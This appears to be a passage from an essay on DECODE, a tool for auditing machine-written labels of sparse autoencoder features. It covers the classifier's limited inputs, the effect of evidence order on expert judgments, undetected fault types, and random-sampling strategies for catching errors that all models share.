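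The classifier's poor results are unsurprising given how little information it receives. In the second and third stages, it receives only 11 numbers per feature, summarising the scores, the consensus and the activations, and none of the text. It will therefore assign the same category to two features with different faults but similar numbers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their reference set reflects one researcher's reading of the categories.

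The case study also shows that the order in which experts see the evidence matters. One expert read the machine-written phrases before the examples. For one feature, the phrase was "missing", and the expert found few matching examples and marked the labels as inadequate. On a closer reading, the expert found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same happened with two more features. The experts who read the examples first made no such reversals, so Kim and colleagues recommend that a system show the evidence before the machine's opinion.

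Some faults would still go undetected. DECODE can't reveal low sensitivity because it doesn't let users type in new text to see whether a feature responds, which one expert wanted to do. The first stage compares only features with fairly similar directions, so it may miss an absorbed feature that shares too little of its direction with the general one. Kim and colleagues also say that output-centric features may need their own category. These features are common about three-quarters of the way through the model, where layer 31 is, so some of the roughly 7,000 "noisy" features may be output-centric features that the experts could not recognise from their inputs.

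### When all the models agree

Having people review only the cases on which models disagree can save time, because at least one model must be wrong in each. But reviewers will then miss any mistake that all the models make, and language models are likely to share some. For example, three explainers might all overlook a spelling pattern, such as the "u" endings that Delphi missed.

More scores do not necessarily help. If all three explainers give the "until" feature the overly broad label "the word 'until'", their consensus is 1, and the label can also get a perfect detection score. DECODE's three classifiers are no more independent, because they learn from the same expert's decisions and the same few numbers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share biases and that confident errors may go unnoticed. Their first phase does show the expert some typical features whether or not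 the models disagree, but only 20 or 30 at each stage.

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features. The explainers disagree about 700 of them and agree on a wrong label for each of another 300. A person who reviews only those 700 will miss all 300 wrong labels. Among the 9,300 features on which the explainers agree, 3.2% have wrong labels, so a random sample of 100 of these would include about three mislabeled features and would have a 96% chance of including at least one.

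One of the experts who tested DECODE asked for such a sample, drawn from the features the classifier had labelled with confidence. The crowdsourced study has a similar safeguard, since 20% of its sampling rule ignores SigLIP. Another option is to sort the evidence into groups, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with heatmaps, and show a person a few members of each group, whether or not any model has flagged them.

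At two minutes per feature, one person can read about 240 features in an eight-hour day. A team might divide these into 100 random features from the agreement pile, 100 disagreements and 40 planted faults, mixed together so the reader can't tell them apart. If the reader caught 80% of the planted faults and found no errors in the random 100, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of the agreed labels had errors of the kinds it had planted.
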